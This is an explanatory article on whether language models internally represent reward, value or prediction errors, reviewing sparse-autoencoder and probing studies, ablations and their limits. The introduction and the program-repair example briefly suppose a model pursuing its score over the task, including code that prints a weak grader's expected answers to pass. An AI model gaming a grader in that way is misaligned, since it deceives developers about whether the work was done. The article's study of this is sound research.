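# What would show that a language model internally represents reward or value

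## What do reward, value and representation mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, and most then train it further by scoring what it writes. Neuroscientists have asked for decades whether anything inside an animal's brain represents reward, or the reward still to come, and this scoring raises the same question about language models. Several research groups have reported such signals in language models, and one group named some of them after dopamine neurons, the brain cells whose firing often tracks how far a reward exceeds what the animal expected. This matters for AI safety because a system that acts on an internal estimate of its own score could end up pursuing the score at the expense of the task.

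Anyone who says that a language model internally represents reward or value is claiming both that the model contains a representation and that it stands for reward, value or a prediction error. People use these words loosely, so each needs a definition before an experiment can count for or against the claim.

### Reward, value and prediction error

The terms "reward" and "value" come from reinforcement learning, in which a system uses a numerical score to improve by trial and error. At step $t$, the system is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. A reward $r_{t+1}$ and a new state follow. The reward is the number that scores the outcome. By definition, it doesn't have to feel like anything to the system, and the system doesn't even have to detect it.

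Many actions pay off only later, so the theory also needs a way to count future rewards. The return adds up everything after step $t$:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a delayed reward counts. The value of a state is the return to expect from it, and an action value is the return to expect after taking a particular action there:

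$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s] \qquad\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

The superscript $\pi$ stands for the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A state's value depends on the policy followed from there. For example, a chess position that has a high value when a grandmaster plays it may have a low value when a beginner does.

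The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures how far one step has changed the outlook:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The temporal-difference error is positive when the outcome is better than $V(s_t)$ implied. As the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* points out, the error is not available until the next state and reward have arrived. A signal for it should therefore appear just after the informative event.

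Language models are an unusually simple case of this scheme. The next state is just the text so far with the new piece added, so the environment adds no randomness, and the reward typically comes once, at the end (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and $\gamma$ is 1, the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou define value this way in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026). To measure TD errors, they estimated a partial answer's chance of success by having the model finish it several times.

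Suppose a model solves a problem in four out of ten attempts. In one attempt, it writes a reasoning step that raises its chance of success to seven in ten. It then finishes, and its answer is correct.

| Moment | Reward | Value from here on | TD error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the answer | none yet | 0.4 | none yet |
| After the reasoning step | 0 | 0.7 | 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 |
| Answer graded right | 1 | 0 (nothing left to earn) | 1 + 0 − 0.7 = +0.3 |

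The two errors add up to 0.6, which is the final reward minus the first estimate. This is true whenever there is no discounting and the way of estimating value doesn't change between steps. Had the answer been wrong, the last error would have been −0.7. If 0.7 was an accurate estimate, the last error averages zero over many attempts, because 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × (−0.7) cancel.

Reward and value can both be high while the error is small. On a problem that the model solves 98 times in 100, a right answer earns the full reward of 1 and the value just before grading is 0.98, so the error is only 0.02.

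Once a language model has chosen its next piece of text, adding it involves no chance, so the action value of a mid-answer step equals the value of the text that includes it. The TD error, which measures how much better the step is than expected, is therefore $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. This is also the step's advantage, or how much better it is than the model's average from the same point.

Some studies work with action values throughout. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, compared a model's activity with the errors of a simple learning program that uses the form

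$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This version assumes that the best available action comes next, whatever the model would in fact do.

### Where the score enters training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer uses the list there and the lists at earlier positions to compute a result, which it adds to the list at that position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Llama 3 70B, the model Demircan and colleagues studied, has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the latest position into a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, appends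 it to the text, and repeats the process.

A language model's weights are numbers learned in training that stay the same while the model is in use. Its activity is the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. A claim that a model represents value partway through a problem is a claim about its activity.

Pretraining sets the weights so that the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of text, and it involves no reward. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and needs a grader, a process that scores the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on people's choices between responses. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is an automatic check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the simplest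 case, a function that returns 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and calls RLVR the standard method where such checks exist, as in mathematics and code.

The model's policy is its distribution over next tokens. In the notation of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training seeks weights $\theta$ that raise the expected reward $r(x,y)$. In its simplest form the update after one response is

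$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \; r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the change in the weights that would make this response more likely, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Reward appears only as a multiplier. A higher reward moves the weights further in that direction, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged. Practical methods first subtract a baseline from the reward so that poor responses become less likely.

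The model does not normally receive its reward. Its input is the prompt and the tokens it has already written. The grader runs after the last token, and the result goes to the program that changes the weights. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses the same training procedure with random rewards, and nothing in the text of a prompt or response would reveal the substitution. The blog post *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* argues against the common comparison of training to feeding a dog biscuits. It describes reward as "the mechanism by which we select parameters" and says the model never receives it.

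One objection in the discussion under *Models Don't "Get Reward"* was that a dog's brain never gets the biscuit either. It gets taste signals that rearrange its connections, much as an update rearranges a model's weights. The comparison is fair, but the timing differs. The taste reaches the dog's brain while the dog is still acting, whereas the grader's verdict arrives after the model has finished writing. In the worked example, the first +0.3 could in principle show up in the model's activity, because the text itself contains the evidence of progress. The second +0.3 depends on a number that is not in the model's input. It could show up only if the verdict appeared in the text, as happens when a prompt reports the scores of earlier attempts or when a coding model runs the tests and reads the output. The post's author granted in the discussion that Decision Transformers do get reward, because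 they take it as an explicit input.

PPO, a common training algorithm, trains a second model, called the value network, alongside the policy. This network estimates the value of each partial response, and PPO uses those estimates to compute advantages. The value network is not, at least directly, the value signal people have found. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reported that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy and leave the value network unsaved or unreleased. The network also doesn't estimate the plain chance of success, because PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step for drifting away from the original model. Newer methods such as GRPO don't use a value network, which saves memory and computation (*RLSR*, 2025).

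Any value signal in a deployed model must therefore lie in the policy's activity. However, according to the same discussion, developers often let the policy and the value network share weights. Learning to predict reward then shapes layers that the deployed model still uses, and some trace of the value estimate may remain in them.

### Four quantities a signal might stand for

An internal signal that rises and falls while a language model works on a task might represent any of four quantities: the reward stated in the prompt, the chance of success at the task, what the grader used in training rewards, or what the model itself favors. For example, suppose a developer asks a model to repair a faulty program, and the prompt promises 10 points for a quick repair and 2 for a slow one. The model has a 0.4 chance of fixing the fault. The grader used in its training ran only three tests per program,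 so code that simply printed the three expected answers was sure to pass. Across many such tasks, the model writes slow, careful repairs, whatever the prompt offers for speed.

The stated reward is text in the prompt, and a model can track it as it would a price or a football score. The model has to do so for in-context reinforcement learning, which means improving at a task from rewards shown in the prompt while the weights stay unchanged. Demircan and colleagues used tasks of this kind. A signal inside the model for points in a game may be unrelated to the scores used to train the model.

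In the worked example, the value is the chance of success. Estimating it doesn't require a grader either. A derivation that has gone wrong tends to continue differently from a sound one, so estimating whether the work is on track could help a model trained only to predict text.

The grader used in training can reward something different from what the developers wanted. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses one function for the proxy reward used in training and another for the reward that the proxy is meant to approximate. In the repair example, printing the expected answers could not fix the program but would certainly have scored. A signal that represented the grader's reward would be high for that response, while a signal that represented real success would be low.

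Researchers infer what the model favors from its choices because, unlike the others, it isn't written down as a number. They look at which outcomes the model brings about, across many situations, when it could have brought about others. Training with a grader pushes the model toward choices that score highly, but doesn't guarantee that it will end up making them.

In ordinary use the four tend to rise and fall together, and there is even a mathematical reason to expect some of the overlap. For an idealized policy that balances reward against keeping its options open,

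$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant and the asterisks mark the ideal case. The probability of a step then directly reflects its advantage. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason to look for value-related information inside a capable model, and they are careful to call it motivation and not proof. It also supplies a reason for caution. In a model close to the ideal, a signal for how likely the model is to take a step would look very much like a signal for how good the step is.

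### When a state counts as a representation

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal activity. *Use and usability* (2026) ranks this as the least demanding concept of representation, under which a state represents anything it statistically depends on. A person's heart rate, for example, represents their excitement. By that standard, a correlation between reward and some pattern in a language model's activity is enough to show that the model represents reward.

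A thermometer on the wall of an empty house meets the standard. The height of its liquid varies with the temperature, even though nothing in the house depends on the reading. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and breaks the circuit that powers the heater. The bend carries the same information as the thermometer, but it also controls the heater. The thermostat's plastic casing expands slightly in the warmth too. Someone with a fine enough ruler could read the temperature off the casing, but the heater would run just as well if the casing didn't expand.

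The strip can also be wrong. A lamp under the thermostat makes the strip bend as though the room were warm, so the heater stays off and the room gets cold. The false reading explains the failure. The need to explain such failures is a large part of why philosophers of cognitive science require more than correlation for representation. Shea (2018) argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that correct representations explain successful behavior and misrepresentations explain failures. In his view, correlation alone can't explain either, because any state correlates with many conditions at once, and usually most strongly with its own immediate causes and effects.

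In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding draws on Shea's account to set three conditions for representation in neural language systems. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activity can misrepresent the property in a particular case. Harding also describes how to test each condition with tools that interpretability researchers already use.

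To test whether a model's activity carries information about a property, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from that activity. If the probe succeeds on examples outside its training set, the activity carries the information. Harding quantifies this with mutual information, $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, the amount by which knowing the activity $h$ reduces uncertainty about the property $Z$. The probe's expected loss cannot fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, so $H(Z)$ minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. For example, if half of a model's answers are right, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given answer is right, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.6 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.4 bits of information about it.

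A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another tool, a network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few active components, called features. Researchers then check whether any feature tracks the quantity they care about. Both tools may find activity that the rest of the model uses, or activity that only correlates with the quantity. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same point more generally, arguing that a system can carry a lot of information about a variable without representing it, if nothing downstream is sensitive to the content.

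To test whether a model uses information encoded in its internal activity, researchers have to change that activity. Ablation sets part of it to zero, while steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction. Harding's strict version of the test requires the intervention to remove information about one property and leave the rest alone. The output should then get worse "in an expected way". Her example, which she credits to a referee, is a model that has to continue "the man with the children". If the activity encodes whether the subject is singular, removing that information should turn a 99% preference for "is" over "are" into a roughly even split. A switch from "is" to "was" would also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model uses information about singular and plural.

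This is why the second condition requires that later processing use the state as information about the quantity in question. If a heavy thermometer is holding down a stack of papers, removing it will let the papers scatter, even though their staying in place never depended on the temperature. Likewise, if zeroing a supposed value signal ruins a model's answers, that shows the activity mattered but not that the model was using it as an estimate of value. Further evidence would have to show that use, for instance in choosing between two approaches to a problem or abandoning one that won't work.

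Testing the condition on error requires the reverse experiment. Harding imagines a model that classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing only the internal state from verb to noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case in a small network that judges whether items are the same. The network internally treats two different inputs as equal, which helps explain its wrong answer.

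A value signal of 0.7 is wrong if the model, continuing from that point, would succeed only two times in ten. A single failure doesn't show that the signal is wrong, because an answer with a 0.7 chance of success still fails three times in ten. When a real value signal is too high, it should lead the model to act as though its prospects were good, and to continue when it ought to start again.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the possibility of error out of the conditions, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the claims less general. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Whatever its place in the theory, the condition on error is worth keeping for reward and value because it helps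 in practice. When a model's estimate is accurate, it agrees with the true odds and all the visible signs of progress, so almost any of them would predict what the model does next. When the estimate is mistaken, they differ, and a researcher can see which one the behavior follows.

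## Which experiments report value and prediction-error signals in language models?

Two studies make the most detailed claims. Demircan and colleagues had language models play simple games and searched the models' activity for the prediction errors that a small learning program would make in the same games. Xu and colleagues had models solve mathematics problems and searched their activity for signals of the chance of a correct answer and of sudden changes in that chance. Models could read every reward in the game prompts but were never shown one in the mathematics problems, so a signal in the second study can come only from the question and the model's own work.

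### Learning a game from the prompt

In the first game, Llama 3 70B picks left or right and sees an apple or an orange but earns no points. It picks left or right again, receives some points, and the episode ends. The same two picks always earn the same points, and the prompt lists all earlier episodes in plain sentences. Demircan and colleagues ran the game 100 times for 30 episodes each. They made the picks in the first seven episodes at random, so the model had something to learn from. Llama 3 70B scored well above chance and often found the best pair of picks, while the smaller 8B version stayed near chance.

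The researchers then asked which simple program would make similar picks. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every step by a fraction $\alpha$ of the TD error:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Because $\delta$ includes the value of the next state, points at the end of an episode gradually raise the value of the first pick that led to them. A "myopic" version sets the discount factor to zero, so it counts only immediate reward. It never learns a preference between the apple and the orange, since neither earns any immediate reward. A third program repeats whatever Llama has picked most often.

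The researchers measured fit by adding up $-\log p$ over Llama's picks, where $p$ is the probability that the program gave to the option Llama picked. Lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, the myopic version 2,864 and the repetition program 5,745, which is worse than guessing. The gap between Q-learning and the myopic version was consistent across runs (a paired t-test gave p = 0.001), but it is small. Llama made 4,600 picks itself, so the gap of 135 is about 0.03 per pick, which means Q-learning gave a typical pick only about 3% more probability than the myopic version did.

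A reviewer suggested a strategy that needs no prediction errors, which is to copy the best-scoring episode so far. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than this rule did, too.

For the internal evidence, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the word "pick", just before each choice. By then the text already contains the result of the previous choice. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the 80 layers, by minimizing

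$$\lVert h - \tilde{h} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1^2,$$

where $h$ is the recorded activity, $\tilde{h}$ is its reconstruction and $z$ lists the activity of the features. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features silent. The training data included two variants of the game in which the points or the effects of the picks changed halfway through, because such changes produce large TD errors.

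The feature that best matched the Q-learning program's TD error was in layer 34. Its correlation with the error was 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The feature also jumped when the rules changed, as the TD error did. Other features tracked action values or immediate rewards, and these became clearer in later layers.

Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error in this comparison over the last four steps, which differs slightly from the textbook definition. They chose four because it gave "a good behavioral and representational fit", so they adjusted the TD error partly to match the activity they were measuring. This doesn't make the match spurious, but 0.58 is the best result of a search over layers, features and at least one setting of the learning program.

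### Switching the feature off

To test whether Llama uses the TD-like feature, Demircan and colleagues set it to zero before each pick and replaced the activity in layer 34 with the autoencoder's resulting reconstruction. Llama's scores fell significantly, and its picks became less like those of Q-learning. As a control, they zeroed the feature in the same layer that was least correlated with TD error, and this did not make the picks less like Q-learning. The control also went through the autoencoder, so imperfect reconstruction can't explain the difference.

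In a second intervention, which the first version of the paper calls clamping, they scaled the feature by −10. Features in later layers then correlated much less with both action values and TD errors. So the feature affects later processing related to these quantities, as well as the next pick. The control does not rule out that the TD-like feature was simply more active or more influential than the comparison feature. Matching features for influence is a general problem in ablation experiments.

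The researchers also repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Neither model played the two-step game as well as Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less accurately. Yet their features correlated with TD errors and action values about as strongly as Llama's. This replicates the correlations, but it counts somewhat against the idea that the features explain successful play, because a model can apparently have them and still play poorly. The replications cover only behavior and correlations, so the ablation results come from Llama alone.

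### Watching another learner, and learning without rewards

In the second task, Llama reads the record of a Q-learning program finding its way across a grid of 25 squares and predicts the program's next move. The program loses a point for each move until it reaches the goal, which earns it one. Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, but a model could improve by memorizing the path. Demircan and colleagues therefore gave Llama the same moves with random rewards, and its predictions got worse. Removing the rewards made no difference while the program was still exploring, but made the predictions worse later. Swapping the rewards' plus and minus signs did less harm than removing the rewards, perhaps because swapped signs still mark the goal as different from every other square.

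The internal correlations were higher here than in the two-step game. The researchers picked four features, each from a different layer and each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, and set them all to zero at once. This made Llama significantly worse at predicting the program's moves, while zeroing the least correlated features from the same layers had very little effect.

On this small grid, the look-up rule predicted moves about as well as Q-learning did, because a fixed start and goal soon lead to a fixed route, and copying the best route then works well. So the researchers enlarged the grid to 49 squares and started each episode somewhere new. The look-up rule stayed around chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. It also did well on squares that had appeared only in the middle of earlier routes, where the look-up rule has nothing to copy. These results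 are the study's strongest behavioral evidence against simple copying. Llama's features also correlated more with action values than with the look-up rule's values on both grids, and the difference was larger on the bigger one. However, these are the action values of the program whose moves Llama predicts, and Llama itself receives no reward.

The third task has no rewards. The prompt is a list of 401 words generated by a random walk around a hidden network of 15 words in three groups of five. Each word has four neighbors, and each neighbor is equally likely to come next, so the best possible accuracy at predicting the next word is 25%. Llama reached 24.3%.

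A prediction error can still exist here, because TD learning works for quantities other than reward. One of these is the successor representation, the number of future visits to each state that one should expect from the present state, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The corresponding error is

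$$\delta = \mathbf{1}_{s_t} + \gamma M(s_{t+1},\cdot) - M(s_t,\cdot),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the present state and a 0 for every other. It has the same form as the TD error for reward, with "which word is this?" in place of "how many points?".

Demircan and colleagues found that Llama's features matched the successor representation better (a correlation of 0.62) than a table of how often one word follows another (0.49). This is evidence against the rival explanation that Llama just counts those transitions. The gap was larger for errors, with correlations of 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for surprise, which is how improbable the next word was according to the table. Setting the best TD-like feature in layer 64 to zero reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, still well above the 6.7% expected from guessing at random among 15 words. The TD correlations recovered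 within a few layers, but the match to the successor representation remained weaker.

This third result broadens the finding but weakens its link to reward. If Llama computes something like a TD error for a list of unrelated nouns, the computation may serve prediction in general. The researchers suggest that TD learning might help a model predict text by helping it represent the broader structure of a sequence. They also list several limits. Their autoencoders are specific to each task, so they can't be used to look for the layer-34 feature in ordinary conversation. The researchers don't know which components of the model compute the signal. And Q-learning is an imperfect account of Llama's behavior, which may also include a simple tendency to repeat itself.

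### A probe for the chance of success

Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict success and then examined which parts of the model's activity it relied on, rather than looking for features and checking what they matched. Their "neurons" are single coordinates of the residual stream.

The value probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It reads the activity at one layer and outputs a single number, $V(s_t)$. For training, the researchers let the language model answer questions, graded each answer 1 or 0, and minimized the sum of the squared errors

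$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} r - V(s_T) & \text{after the last token} \\ \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) & \text{before that,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the grade and $\gamma$ is almost exactly 1. The last line of each answer pulls the final estimate toward the grade, and every earlier estimate has to agree with the one that follows it. The researchers preferred this to predicting the grade directly because a direct prediction could lean on fixed properties of the question, such as its topic.

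They then tested the probe after the model had read the question but before it had written anything. At that point, only fixed properties of the question are available. The probe may well detect the model's own estimate of its chances of success, but the test can't distinguish that estimate from a difficulty cue in the question's wording.

To find the neurons, the researchers ranked the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe's hidden layer. They then removed the lowest-ranked coordinates and tested the rest. They measured the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong. Random scoring gives 0.5. The AUC barely fell even when they removed 99% of the coordinates, and they called the remaining ones value neurons. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 3,584 coordinates per token, 1% is about 36 coordinates.

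Xu and colleagues argue that such a small set is plausible. To predict a yes-or-no outcome $R$ from activity $h$, one needs only a single number,

$$T(h) = \log \frac{p(h \mid R=1)}{p(h \mid R=0)},$$

so a handful of coordinates could hold it. The pruning results fit that, but they show only that the surviving 1% is enough for the probe. If the information were spread widely across the stream, a new probe trained on a random 1% might do nearly as well, and "concentrated" would then be the wrong word.

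The researchers found the flat curves in models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Phi) on mathematics and science questions, and in a Qwen model on coding and instruction-following. On another set of mathematics problems, they tested the probe at the end of the answer instead of the beginning, and the AUC stayed mostly above 0.8.

The value neurons also overlap between models. The researchers compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other developers had trained from it using RLVR. At the 99% cut, the original model shared about 44% of its value neurons with each trained model, compared with 1% expected by chance. Much of whatever these neurons carry was therefore in place before RLVR rewarded the models for correct answers. This is consistent with the idea that estimating whether work is on track is useful for predicting text.

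### Question length as a rival

If value neurons hold the model's estimate of its own chance of success, they should predict success better than simple alternatives. Xu and colleagues compared them with a probe on the full activity, the model's stated confidence, the probability of its first token, and the length of the question. Over four models and two benchmarks, MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions), value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length, 0.60 for the full-activity probe, 0.52 for stated confidence and 0.48 for first-token probability.

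| Model | MATH500: value neurons | MATH500: question length | ARC: value neurons | ARC: question length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Counting the words in a question, which requires no training or access to the model, beat the value neurons on both benchmarks for Qwen3.5-0.8B and nearly tied with them for Gemma on mathematics. The comparison favored the neurons, because the researchers reported their AUC at the best pruning level. The results for Llama and Phi suggest that the probe picks up something beyond length. Comparing questions of equal length, or checking what the probe adds to a prediction that already uses length, would show how much.

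The probe carries over to new material. After training on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an AUC of 0.69 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 0.66 for question length.

### "Dopamine neurons"

The second probe was trained to predict changes in the chance of success. Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs and used repeated completions to estimate the chance of success at every break. A paragraph's TD error is, in effect, the change from the estimate before it to the estimate after it. The probe, which had only 32 hidden units, learned to predict this error from the model's activity during the paragraph. The researchers pruned it in the same way and called the surviving coordinates dopamine neurons.

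They kept only paragraphs whose TD error was larger than 0.3 in either direction, for both training and testing. This excludes a step that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, and every correct step on a problem that the model nearly always solves. It also excludes all the paragraphs in which little changed, which are an important test because a prediction-error signal should stay near its baseline when events go as expected. The remaining paragraphs are all large gains or large losses, so a probe can do well just by telling good paragraphs from bad ones.

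An appendix compares four cut-offs. With Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the TD errors, averaged over all layers, was 0.15 for a cut-off of 0.1, 0.27 for 0.2, 0.28 for 0.3 and 0.19 for 0.4. Xu and colleagues take this as support for 0.3, which gave the highest correlation. But even that average correlation is weak, and the correlation is weaker at the lower cut-offs, which include smaller errors.

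Another difficulty is that they rescaled each coordinate of the activity by its mean and spread over the whole answer, so the figure for an early paragraph depends partly on text the model had not yet written. A signal the model could use at the time would have to work without that information.

The most vivid evidence comes from a single coordinate, number 1,517 in layer 5. In one example, the model starts with poor prospects but eventually succeeds, and the coordinate peaks as the model finds the key steps. In another, the model starts well but makes a mistake, and the coordinate dips at the mistake. The same coordinate was among the top 50 in its layer on a second set of mathematics problems and behaved similarly. The researchers selected these examples, which don't show how often the coordinate peaks when nothing good has happened.

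The researchers also tested the probe by using it to guide the model's writing. At each paragraph break, they had the model write four possible continuations and kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when choosing among the four at random and 67.3% with the best alternative method, which asks the model how likely each continuation is to be correct.

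The gain varied a lot between models. On the smaller Qwen model, the probe reached 79.6%, against 78.7% for asking the model and 77.3% for random choice. On the larger one, it reached 82.7%, four points above the next-best method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was about level with a simple majority vote over complete answers (54.6% and 54.2%). The researchers averaged three runs and gave no margins of error for these results, so the small differences mean little. The larger differences suggest that the models' activity contains usable information about the quality of a step. But an outside program made the choices in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself uses that information.

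### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model uses its value neurons by ablating them. In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with RLVR, they set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH500, where the intact model scored 75.2%. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen at random, by training a probe to predict the next token, by weight size, and by Wanda, a method for finding the important parts of a network.

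| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

The value neurons clearly matter, since no other selection lowered accuracy nearly as much in any layer. Wanda's selection, which makes no reference to reward, still lowered it by 27 points in layer 3. At 1.2% accuracy, the model solves six of 500 problems. A model that had lost only its sense of how well it was doing might give up too soon or persist with bad approaches, but it would be unlikely to fail at almost everything.

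The researchers tried other tasks to find out whether the damage was specific. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC. Accuracy changed little on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on PopQA and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on EntityQuestions. So these neurons matter more for reasoning than for recall. However, reasoning differs from recall in more than its dependence on value, since a long derivation also gives small errors more chances to accumulate. Layer 2 is also where ablation harmed mathematics least, so ablating layer 5 might reduce factual recall more.

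These results might instead reflect a few coordinates that take unusually large values in most language models. Disturbing these coordinates can wreck the output whatever they represent. An appendix addresses this with four more comparisons in layer 2, based on earlier methods for finding such outliers. The most harmful one, which targets "rogue dimensions", lowered MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, a much smaller drop than the value neurons produced. This is evidence against the outlier explanation but doesn't rule it out, and the researchers still list overlap with large activations as a possible confound.

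A further appendix reports what they call functional coherence. In Qwen-2.5-14B, they zeroed value neurons in early layers and tracked coordinate 1,517 in layer 5. Its peaks and troughs moved, and it no longer followed the TD error. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left its curve largely intact. This evidence for a connected "reward subsystem" comes from the curve of one coordinate, and they zeroed 20% of the coordinates rather than 1%. It would be surprising if later activity did not change after such a large intervention on influential coordinates.

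Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about how much their ablations establish. In their conclusion, they write that the ablations "confirm that value neurons are specifically tied to reward signals", but where they describe the ablations, they claim "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". The more cautious wording is correct. They add that a probe trained on a different set of answers from the same model might select different neurons, and that they haven't determined how stable the selection is. They did not study models larger than 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear grade, and they present the neuroscience terms as an analogy.

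They list neuron stability and large activations as open problems, and in the same passage they thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication. They write that the replication improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report its findings.

### Other readings of success from internal activity

Xu and colleagues describe several earlier results in which a model's activity predicted its success, without relying on value neurons. *No Answer Needed* (2025) showed that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activity, can predict from the question alone whether the coming answer will be right. Xu and colleagues include this method in their comparison as the full-activity probe, and its average score was slightly lower than that of question length. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2026) studied models that do part of their reasoning in internal activity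 instead of text, and found that a classifier could distinguish activity that led to right answers from activity that led to wrong ones. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States* (2025) used a score from the activity to choose the best of several finished answers.

These studies decode correctness, and Xu and colleagues also used correctness as the reward in their experiments. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) tried to separate reward from correctness. The researchers trained language models to move through a maze of emoji that have no obvious good or bad associations, rewarding moves onto one emoji and punishing moves onto another. From the trained models' activity, they extracted one direction for rewarded paths and one for punished paths, then tested both on tasks unrelated to the maze.

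The punishment direction raised the probability of words for failure and impossibility, and it aligned with the model's internal directions for negative emotions. Steering with it made models give negative reports about themselves. The directions also separated right from wrong answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers the model gave with similar confidence. They had similar effects in models never trained on the maze, so the researchers think reinforcement learning made use of something already there. They interpret it as an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals.

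Of these studies, only the maze study starts with a reward that the experimenters assigned arbitrarily, so any link to correctness had to be discovered rather than built into the definition. But its directions come from contrasting rewarded and punished moves, so they may only separate good from bad, whereas an estimate of value would have to grow in proportion to the reward.

| Study | Quantity | Method | Intervention |
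| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demircan and colleagues, two-step game | TD error and action value for points in the prompt | SAE features compared with a Q-learning program; best correlation with TD error 0.58 | Zeroing one feature lowered scores; scaling it by −10 weakened later correlations |
| Demircan and colleagues, grid | TD error and action value of another learner | SAE features; correlations of 0.75 or more for the four ablated features | Zeroing four features worsened predictions of the learner's moves |
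| Demircan and colleagues, word network | TD error for future visits, with no reward | SAE features; best correlation with TD error 0.60 | Zeroing one feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, value neurons | Chance of a correct answer | Probe trained by TD learning, then pruned to 1% of coordinates | Zeroing them lowered MATH500 accuracy from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0% |
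| Xu and colleagues, dopamine neurons | Change in the chance of success over a paragraph, if above 0.3 in size | Probe trained on estimates from repeated completions, then pruned | None on the neurons themselves; the probe's scores guided a search |
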